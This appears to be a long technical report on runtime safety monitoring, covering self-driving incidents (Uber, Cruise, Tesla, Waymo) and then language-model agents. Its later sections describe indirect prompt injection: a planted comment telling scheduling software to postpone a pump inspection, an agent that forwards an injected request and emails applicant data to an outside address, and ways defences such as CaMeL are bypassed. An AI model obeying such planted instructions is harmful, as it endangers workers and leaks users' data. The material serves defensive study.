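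In the first test, the researchers stuck a picture of a car on a box and put it in the road. The camera component reported a truck, while the laser component recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. The disagreement did not show which component was wrong. The majority vote that their design calls for would need a third component.

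In the second test, a person lay in the road. The training pictures had not included people in this position, so the anomaly detector raised an alarm and the car stopped. The researchers then retrained the component with the recorded scene. When they repeated the test, the component recognised the person and the anomaly detector raised no alarm, so stopping depended on the ordinary driving software. Recognising a scene after training on it is weak evidence that the component would recognise another person lying in another road.

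Each test used one staged scene, and Aslam and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates. They tested the two monitors separately and did not test the switch to the fallback perception system in their design.

### Adding the causes of hazards to an uncertainty estimate

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines an ODD check with an uncertainty estimate. Its example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. The analysis begins with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes back to measurable conditions, such as visibility below 60 metres or rain of at least 0.77 centimetres an hour. This chain is turned into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each step. The network also includes the variation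 measured by Monte Carlo dropout and an estimate of how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios.

During operation, the car enters its current measurements and calculates a confidence that the component is working safely. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. The component works 99% of the time in clear air and 80% of the time in fog, and fog is present 5% of the time. A fog sensor is right 90% of the time in either case. When it reports fog, the probability that there really is fog is:

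(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

The confidence in the component is then 0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.99, or about 93%. Unlike a fixed limit, this method accounts for possible errors in the monitor's own sensor.

The result is only as reliable as the probabilities, which experts initially supply. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance can use simulations to refine both these probabilities and the limits of the domain. But two of the rules learned this way contradict each other. In the same light and fog, one puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while the other allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain stays below a certain level. The researchers demonstrated the method in the driving simulator CARLA and obtained confidence values, but they did not measure whether low confidence predicted errors.

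### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to alert a person. Cima and colleagues assessed a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. They rated a failure as minor if the system reports it to the crew, because the pilots can look out for traffic themselves. The rating rises two classes, to hazardous, if the system fails silently while another aircraft is a threat. Both ratings assume that the pilots stay attentive despite having the system, and after the 737 MAX accidents such an assumption needs evidence.

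When nobody can take over in time, engineers can use the Simplex pattern. A complex controller, which may be a learned component, normally runs the system, and a decision module switches control to a simple, verified controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. The safety argument then depends on the simple controller and the decision module, so it holds however the learned component fails.

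The decision module needs a definition of the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. It must switch to that controller while the system is in one of these states, with enough margin for whatever the learned component might do before the switch takes effect.

The formula used to calculate the robot vehicle's minimum distance also shows when a car should switch. At 50 km/h, if detection and switching together take half a second instead of the robot's 1 second, and the other values stay the same, the distance is about 29 metres instead of 40. The decision module can therefore wait until an obstacle is 30 metres away before switching. On ice that limits braking to 1 m/s², the car would need more than 100 metres, so switching at 30 metres would be far too late.

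For the switch to be safe, several conditions have to hold:

- The simple controller works from every state in which it may receive control, and its own operating assumptions, such as the grip of the road, are true.
- The decision module gets its information from a source that does not fail together with the learned component. Speed is easy to measure independently, but an obstacle that the camera missed may have no other sensor to reveal it.
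- Detection, switching and recovery all fit into the time available.
- Control does not jump back and forth. The system should return to the learned component only after conditions have been clearly good for a while.
- A safe fallback exists. Stopping is usually safe in a car park and can be deadly on a motorway, and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 did further harm by pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it.

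Cima and colleagues describe an example that comes close to meeting these conditions, an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using a neural network to find the centre line. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off course, or if a conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network. An autoencoder also checks for unfamiliar images, but its designers did not trust it enough to rely on it for safety.

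Cima and colleagues doubt that the pattern works for harder tasks. Recognising another aircraft on the runway may require a monitor as complex as the component it checks, in which case they would rather put the effort into the component. The switch can also add unexpected behaviour, and even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, not make the component work. Daedalean builds flight systems based on neural networks, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but perception does pose this difficulty. The fallback that Aslam and colleagues propose recognises pedestrians in laser data as upright cylinders, which would presumably be a poor match for the person lying in the road.

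Frequent false alarms also mean that the fallback has to be good enough for ordinary use, because it will often take over. With all three of the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested, it would take over from the runway component on about 41% of the pictures.

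## What happened when driving systems met conditions that had not been planned for?

Automated cars have encountered situations that their designers did not plan for. American investigators and regulators have published enough about several of these cases to show which assumption failed. In each of the two worst cases, a car hit a pedestrian while its sensors were working normally.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

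On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was inside its operational design domain (ODD). Uber allowed the software to drive on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry, lit and mapped, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph.

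The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian near a crosswalk would cross, but Uber's engineers had not assigned that goal to pedestrians elsewhere. The software could still have inferred from this pedestrian's movement that she was crossing if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never did, and each time her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions.

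| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
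| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for 1 second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and the design called only for a gradual slowdown in that case. The car hit her at about 39 mph.

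The late recognition mattered more than the pause. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so by a rough calculation, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. The company trained its human operators for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians on the road. Testing the software the same way at night, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, might have exposed the flaw in its design. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times, but that had not led the company to correct the flaw.

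Uber also assumed that the operator would watch the road and take over, but she was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Uber had evidence against this assumption as well, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. During that time, it reduced the crew from two people to one. Supervisors could have tested the assumption by regularly reviewing the cabin video, but they rarely did.

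The car already had an independent check, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off because its own radars and Volvo's might interfere with each other. When Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash with a standard car of the same model, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for people crossing the road anywhere, keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and brake without pausing first. It also left Volvo's system on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a 1-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

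### A collision misread as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, as Carrier Management (2024) reports.

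After hitting a pedestrian and stopping, a Cruise robotaxi moved off again with her underneath. The software had classified the impact as a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software had the car's position wrong. It was trying to reach the lane next to the kerb, but the car was already in it.

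Pulling over is a fallback, and here it assumed that the software had correctly identified the kind of collision and that nobody would be in the way when the car moved. Both assumptions depend on perception when a person may be too close for the sensors. Most of the woman's body was out of the laser scanner's view. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her.

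A plausibility check could have helped, because the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the woman before the first collision, and a pedestrian who disappears at the moment of an impact is probably still close to the car. A rule that the taxi must not move until its software had located her would have worked even though the software had misclassified the collision. Staged collisions in which a dummy ended up under the car could have shown the need for such a rule.

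California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024) reports in a safety analysis that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut its workforce by 24%.

### A monitor that may warn too late

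Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), needs an attentive driver despite its name. It has a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla began using this monitor when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2024 into crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) suspects that the monitor fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA was also examining six more crashes for a possible connection.

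One operating assumption is that the monitor will warn the driver early enough to act. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that in crashes NHTSA reviewed, warnings came only just before impact. A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres a second, so a warning one second before impact leaves almost no room to brake, even if the driver reacts instantly.

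Tesla could measure this by replaying recordings of low sun, fog and dust, counting the missed alarms and measuring how many seconds of warning the other alarms gave. Radar would be a more independent check, since glare does not affect it.

NHTSA has not published a finding of a defect so far. In a letter dated 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*), it was still asking Tesla for data on whether drivers get enough time to respond.

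### School buses and a disputed repair

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo were stopping or slowing for such buses and then driving on too early. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year, including one with a student still crossing the road.

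Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December over an error in how they responded to stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company connects the error with features that keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles. Making way for a priority vehicle is usually right, but beside a stopped school bus it conflicts with the duty to wait. The designers had in effect assumed that this conflict would not arise.

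*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. Testing every release with a school bus that keeps its lights flashing long after the car has stopped could have revealed the error before August.

Waymo said that updates installed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the updates had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after them. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). These statements could all be true. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so Waymo's cars could outperform them and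 still break the law repeatedly, and later updates may have fixed what the earlier ones missed. The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately.

### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark signals, which its cars treat as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for a response and added to the traffic jams.

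Waymo introduced these checks earlier in its deployment, according to Future Transport-News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage*. They work as long as requests are rare and arrive independently. Suppose the support system can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 3. If a power cut raises that to 20, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 30 minutes to answer. Each car may be following a sensible rule, so testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, but simulating the whole fleet with every signal off could.

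This is a common-cause failure, like the shared faults that defeat redundant sensors. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so the order of release mattered. That order is hard to manage if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in waves. It then began an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive.

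### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The designers had evidently not ensured that the car, after detecting water, would stop if the water was too deep to cross. Tests at road speed with water of different depths could have exposed this. As a first remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, which narrows the operational design domain (ODD) but does not make the car better at judging water.

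By June, Waymo's cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). The company stopped using freeways, recalled 3,871 cars, and later resumed freeway service after making changes. On 5 November, three of its taxis entered another closed construction zone, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo taxi tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway.

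On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states. It filed another recall on 19 November, but its remedy for closed lanes was still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

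The engineers assumed that the repair would also work at closures they had not seen, and in November that assumption failed. They could have tested this assumption by setting aside some recorded closures, with different arrangements of cones, signs and vehicles, and using them only after the repair was finished.

### Why crash counts and averages do not settle the matter

A single school-bus violation shows that a car can drive on too early. Calculating how often this happens also requires the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which the recall and the news reports do not include. The 19 violations by Waymo's cars in Austin would be a rate of 1% if the cars met 1,900 stopped buses, or 0.1% if they met 19,000.

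The count may also be incomplete, because the 19 violations are only those the school district documented. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further fatal crashes in federal records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. A report that the system was engaged also does not establish that it caused the crash.

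Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers, roads and crashes it chose. If they are roughly right, the cars prevent many injuries.

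An 82% reduction can still hide a dangerous condition. Suppose a driverless car has only 13% of the human injury-crash rate on 999 miles out of 1,000, but 50 times the human rate on the remaining mile, where it meets something its designers did not plan for. For simplicity, let the human rate be the same everywhere. The car's overall rate, as a share of the human one, is then:

0.999 × 0.13 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.18

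That is an 82% reduction. If the company expands to roads where the same condition makes up 1% of the miles, the result is 0.99 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 50 ≈ 0.63, and the reduction shrinks to 37% even though the car is the same.

Crash rates also miss failures that, by chance, don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed freeway lanes, so those incidents don't affect its crash rate, although the DMV considered them an imminent hazard to the people working there. A more direct measure would be the share of closures, stopped buses or dark signals that the cars handle correctly. To calculate it, the operator would have to record every encounter, including those where nothing went wrong.

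## How can the data that a language-model agent reads be checked?

Almost everything a language-model agent knows about the world reaches it as text that a person or another program produced. An agent that schedules pump maintenance might read:

- instructions from its developers and from the maintenance manager
- documents it looks up, such as the pump's manual
- results from its tools, such as a database query
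- stored memory, meaning notes it saved during earlier work
- sensor values written out as text, such as "bearing temperature 180"

The software around the language model joins all of this into one long text, with markers showing where each part came from. Developers train models to give the manager's instructions more weight than a comment in a log. This training makes the right behaviour likely but doesn't guarantee it.

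### A counterpart for each sensor check

Most of the checks on a sensor signal have a counterpart for an agent's data, though some of the counterparts are still proposals.

| Sensor check | Counterpart for an agent | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Format and unit | A schema, which lists the required fields and gives each a type, a unit and a permitted range | Common in ordinary software, and tested with agents |
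| Freshness | A time of measurement and an expiry time for each reading, document and stored note | Timestamps are common, but each developer decides whether the agent must obey an expiry time |
| Authenticated source | A digital signature, plus a provenance label that stays with the data | Signatures are common, while labels that follow data through an agent are mostly research prototypes |
| Physical plausibility | Range, rate and model checks | Available for numbers, with no general counterpart for free text |
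| Agreement between sources | A comparison of sources that have different origins | Recommended for agents, with little evidence so far |

Agents that help run computer networks and cloud services already face these problems, because they read logs and propose repairs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. One agent it describes could propose only settings that fitted a schema, and its developers tested it on network equipment from several makers. Bilal and colleagues warn that acting on a summary is unsafe if nobody can trace it to log lines and timestamps. They want the agent to run at least one test that could disprove its diagnosis before any change that could affect many users. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, and much weaker evidence for agents that make changes.

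A signature does more than the checksum on a sensor message. Anyone who alters a message can calculate a new checksum for it, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. The receiver therefore knows who sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. But like a checksum, a signature can't reveal a reading that was already wrong when it was sent.

### A temperature of 180

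Suppose the maintenance agent queries the plant's database for a pump's bearing temperature and receives "180", without a unit. If the reading is in Fahrenheit, the bearing is at 82 °C, which is normal for this pump, but if it is in Celsius, the pump should be shut down. A range check that accepts anything from −40 to 250 would pass the number in either case. A schema that requires a unit would reject it, which stops the agent from guessing, although the true temperature remains unknown.

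Bilal and colleagues give a rule for a similar case in networks. If two changes both pass every check but would send traffic along different paths, the agent has to ask the operator which one they meant, even if one looks like a reasonable default. Here the candidates are a routine inspection and a shutdown, so the agent should ask too.

The agent can look for evidence in the meantime. If the same sensor showed 81 °C ten minutes ago, a reading of 180 °C would mean a rise of about 10 degrees a minute. If engineers know that the bearing normally heats by no more than 3 degrees a minute, the reading is more likely to be in Fahrenheit. But a bearing that has lost its oil could heat much faster, so this check is least reliable in the most serious emergency. A reading from a handheld thermometer would be better evidence.

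The agent then finds a shift report and a contractor's summary, and both give the temperature as 180 °C. Both authors copied the number from the same log entry, where a form had automatically added "°C", so the second document doesn't confirm the first. If one log entry in 100 has the wrong unit, two copies of one entry are both wrong once in 100 cases, while two independent entries would both be wrong about once in 10,000. This is a common-cause failure with a beta factor of 100%, and a third copy would not help. If each report cited the log line it came from, the agent could count original entries instead of documents.

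The log entry also has a comment field, where someone has written that the sensor is clean and that scheduling software should mark the pump as inspected and move the next visit to next year. Security researchers call an instruction hidden in data an indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, nobody visits a pump that may be overheating. The checks in the table may not stop this, because the comment can be recent, correctly formatted and signed by a technician who is authorized to write comments.

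### Where the comparison with sensors breaks down

A wrong reading can't give a pressure controller a new task, because the controller can only compare readings with a fixed value, such as 2.6 bar. But a language model receives data and commands as the same kind of text, so a bad input can make an agent that runs a pump take a different action, even one unrelated to the pump.

The other difference is that someone may have planted the error deliberately. Diagnostic coverage measured on random faults therefore doesn't apply to deliberate ones. A check that catches 99% of random faults may catch none of an attacker's, because the attacker can look for faults in the remaining 1% and use only those. Filters that search incoming text for suspicious instructions have repeatedly failed against testers who adapt their attacks to the filter.

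Attackers can also defeat a comparison between sources. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen. One model checked the screenshot and another checked the code behind the web page. A fake cookie banner and an attack hidden in the pixels of an image both got past this defence. The two checkers in the banner tests were models from different companies, so the failure was not simply due to using two copies of the same model. Checkers told to look only for narrow signs of an attack missed other kinds of attack, but broadening the search made them obstruct too many legitimate tasks.

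### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some designers have stopped trying to recognise bad text. They look at where the text came from and limit what it can influence. Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern uses two language models, one that chooses actions without seeing untrusted data, and one that reads the data but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this pattern into a working system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it operates. For the pump, it would go roughly like this:

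1. The planning model reads the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the temperature, asks for a shutdown if it is above 120 °C, books a routine inspection otherwise, and attaches a summary of the comments.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the comments, it passes them to the second model, which returns a summary.
3. The interpreter records which sources each value depends on. Before every use of a tool, it can check this record against a policy, for instance that no data from the plant may go to an outside address.

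The planted instruction reaches only the second model. It may spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that postpones the inspection, because the program was complete before the second model read the comment.

The planning model needs a description of the data's format in advance, since it writes the program without seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL worked well. This requirement also helps with the pump, because whoever writes the description can state the unit there. But if they write "°C" for a sensor that reports Fahrenheit, the plan will be wrong and CaMeL will still carry it out.

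The record in step 3 is a form of information-flow control, an older security method in which every value carries a label. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two labels, "untrusted" and "secret". A value calculated from several others takes on all their labels, so a date that the agent works out from an untrusted comment is also untrusted, and the booking tool can refuse it.

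Such rules can block an action even when the content behind it looks harmless. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the system blocks an agent's email to an approved address because the address came from retrieved text and the user had not asked for any email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, states more generally that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as from its content. A comment that reads "82 °C" contains nothing suspicious, but it is dangerous if it leads the agent to cancel a shutdown.

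Labels spread quickly, and an agent that could never act on untrusted data would be of little use in a plant full of handwritten comments. The system therefore needs a way to remove a label, for example after an engineer has confirmed the unit. Garby and colleagues make removal a separate command in the program, so that a reviewer can find every place where it happens. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the dual-LLM pattern in another way, by letting a model that has read untrusted text keep using tools as long as the labels permit each use.

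### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a collection of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks to which researchers can add planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the system the paper proposes. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, the highest rate of the three systems it compared, but completed far fewer tasks than the paper's own system.

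Both results come from people with a competing design, who had to adapt CaMeL to their own test set-up. *MetaPermit* (2026) shows how much the results can depend on the language model. With MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL usually retrieved the right data and then stopped before doing what the user had asked. A security test counts this as a blocked attack, but in a plant it could mean that nobody books the inspection, which is what the attacker wanted.

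Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. With CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They expect the loss to shrink as models get better at writing programs. Their security results come from a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents and 949 attacked tasks per model:

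| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average falls from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all the improvement comes from the two models at the top of the table. These attacks already rarely worked on the newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect the particular attacks tested, since adaptive attackers in large trials have succeeded against every leading model.

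CaMeL also requires more computation. In tests with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as without a defence. More generally, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes many existing information-flow control methods as too slow for agents that have to respond quickly.

Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks in step 3 halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues left these checks off, so their figures reflect only the benefits and drawbacks of separating the two models, without any rules about where data may go.

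### What provenance does not protect

Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a program runs. The pump program can call for a shutdown or a routine inspection, and anyone who can change the temperature reading from 180 °C to 82 °C can replace the shutdown with the inspection. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee, because both branches were part of the plan. Safety engineers already face the same problem with clogged gauges, so the agent still needs the plausibility checks, as well as a trustworthy source for any value that can cancel a protective action.

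The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and also sent the email.

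They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents that reads untrusted data will accept some request that lets the data change the plan. To prevent this, they give each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models, but task success on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

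Errors in the tracking are harder to see. Garby and colleagues describe a program that starts with the answer "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never attaches the "secret" label to the answer. An email can then reveal that the customer is rich. They also found that CaMeL does not track an ordinary retry loop around its interpreter. An attacker who can see whether the policy blocked each attempt could use the loop to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time.

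Garby and colleagues wrote an agent and gave a computer-checked proof that its label tracking is correct. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Few companies use any of these methods, and no mainstream agent product had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern when SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* appeared in 2026. Simpler controls outside the model are available now. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend filtering out data the user is not allowed to see, so that it never reaches the model. They also recommend that a separate program check every tool call and block any that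 no rule allows, and that a person approve actions with serious consequences. Such a program could stop the maintenance agent from postponing an inspection without the manager's approval, whatever the comment field contains.

### How often current models obey planted instructions

Without a separation like CaMeL's, an agent's security depends largely on how well the model itself resists attacks. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports tests in which attackers had refined their methods on the same scenarios. The attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two rows below and 10 in the third. The figures are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason before it acts.

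| Use | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once | The same with Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The filters in the first two rows inspect incoming data. In the browser test, a second filter also blocks dangerous actions, and no attack got through both filters in any of the 129 scenarios. By the formula for road tests, this result shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2.3% of such scenarios can be broken with 10 attempts. This bound applies only to scenarios like the ones tested, and an attacker can look for different ones.

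Anthropic also used a set of 1,130 attacks that it had developed with the security company Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other model developers. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was measuring a competitor's model here, though it tested its own models without additional safeguards and competitors' models in their publicly available form.

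The same models ranked differently in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against its sister models Terra and Luna. Sol was the weakest of the three in these tests but the strongest in Anthropic's test with 15 attempts, where the rates were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Success rates from one set of attacks evidently can't be relied on to predict how the models will rank under another.

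The averages also don't show how success rates differ between scenarios. In the computer-use test without filters, attackers succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, they succeeded in about 7.5% of 200 attempts. Before relying on such an average for the maintenance agent, a plant would need to know which kind of scenario its own comment fields resemble.

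## Can an agent be given a hazard analysis and an operating domain?

Carmakers use a hazard analysis to identify which of a system's actions could hurt someone, and an operational design domain (ODD) to define when it should not act at all. An agent's developers can't answer these questions by checking the data it reads, but they can write both documents for it. The documents have to cover things that rarely matter for a car, such as write permissions and network connections.

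### STPA step by step

In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether a person or a program gives them. The method suits agents because it doesn't start from a list of the ways a component can break. The engineer Nancy Leveson based it on the observation that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component works as designed.

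Suppose the maintenance agent may change inspection dates in the plant's database. The analysis has six steps:

1. List the losses, which are the outcomes to prevent. Here, a pump fails and injures a worker.
2. List the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. Here, a pump runs with an overheating bearing and nobody inspects it.
3. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what information comes back. The manager instructs the agent, the agent sets the dates, and technicians follow them. Temperature readings and the technicians' reports go back to the agent.
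4. Go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, shown in the table below.
5. Work out causal scenarios, which explain why someone or something would give the unsafe command, or why a safe command would have no effect.
6. Write constraints that prevent the unsafe control actions or their causes.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the agent |
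|---|---|
| Not giving a command that is needed | It books no inspection for an overheating pump |
| Giving a command that causes a hazard | It postpones the inspection of an overheating pump |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It books an urgent inspection two days after the alarm |
| Stopping a command too soon or applying it too long | It allows longer gaps between inspections while a pump is idle, and keeps them after the pump restarts |

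Causal scenarios for the second row include the agent treating the bearing as cool because a reading has no unit, relying on an old note that the pump is switched off, or following an instruction that someone planted in a comment. For the first row, the agent may have booked the visit correctly, but the database never sent it to a technician.

### A constraint that a program can check

"The agent must not postpone the inspection of a pump that may be overheating" is a sensible constraint, but a program can't check it until someone defines "may be overheating". A checkable version could require the database to reject a later inspection date unless all of these are true:

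- The pump's latest temperature reading has a unit and a valid signature, and is less than an hour old.
- The reading is below 100 °C.
- The new date is at most 90 days after the last completed inspection.

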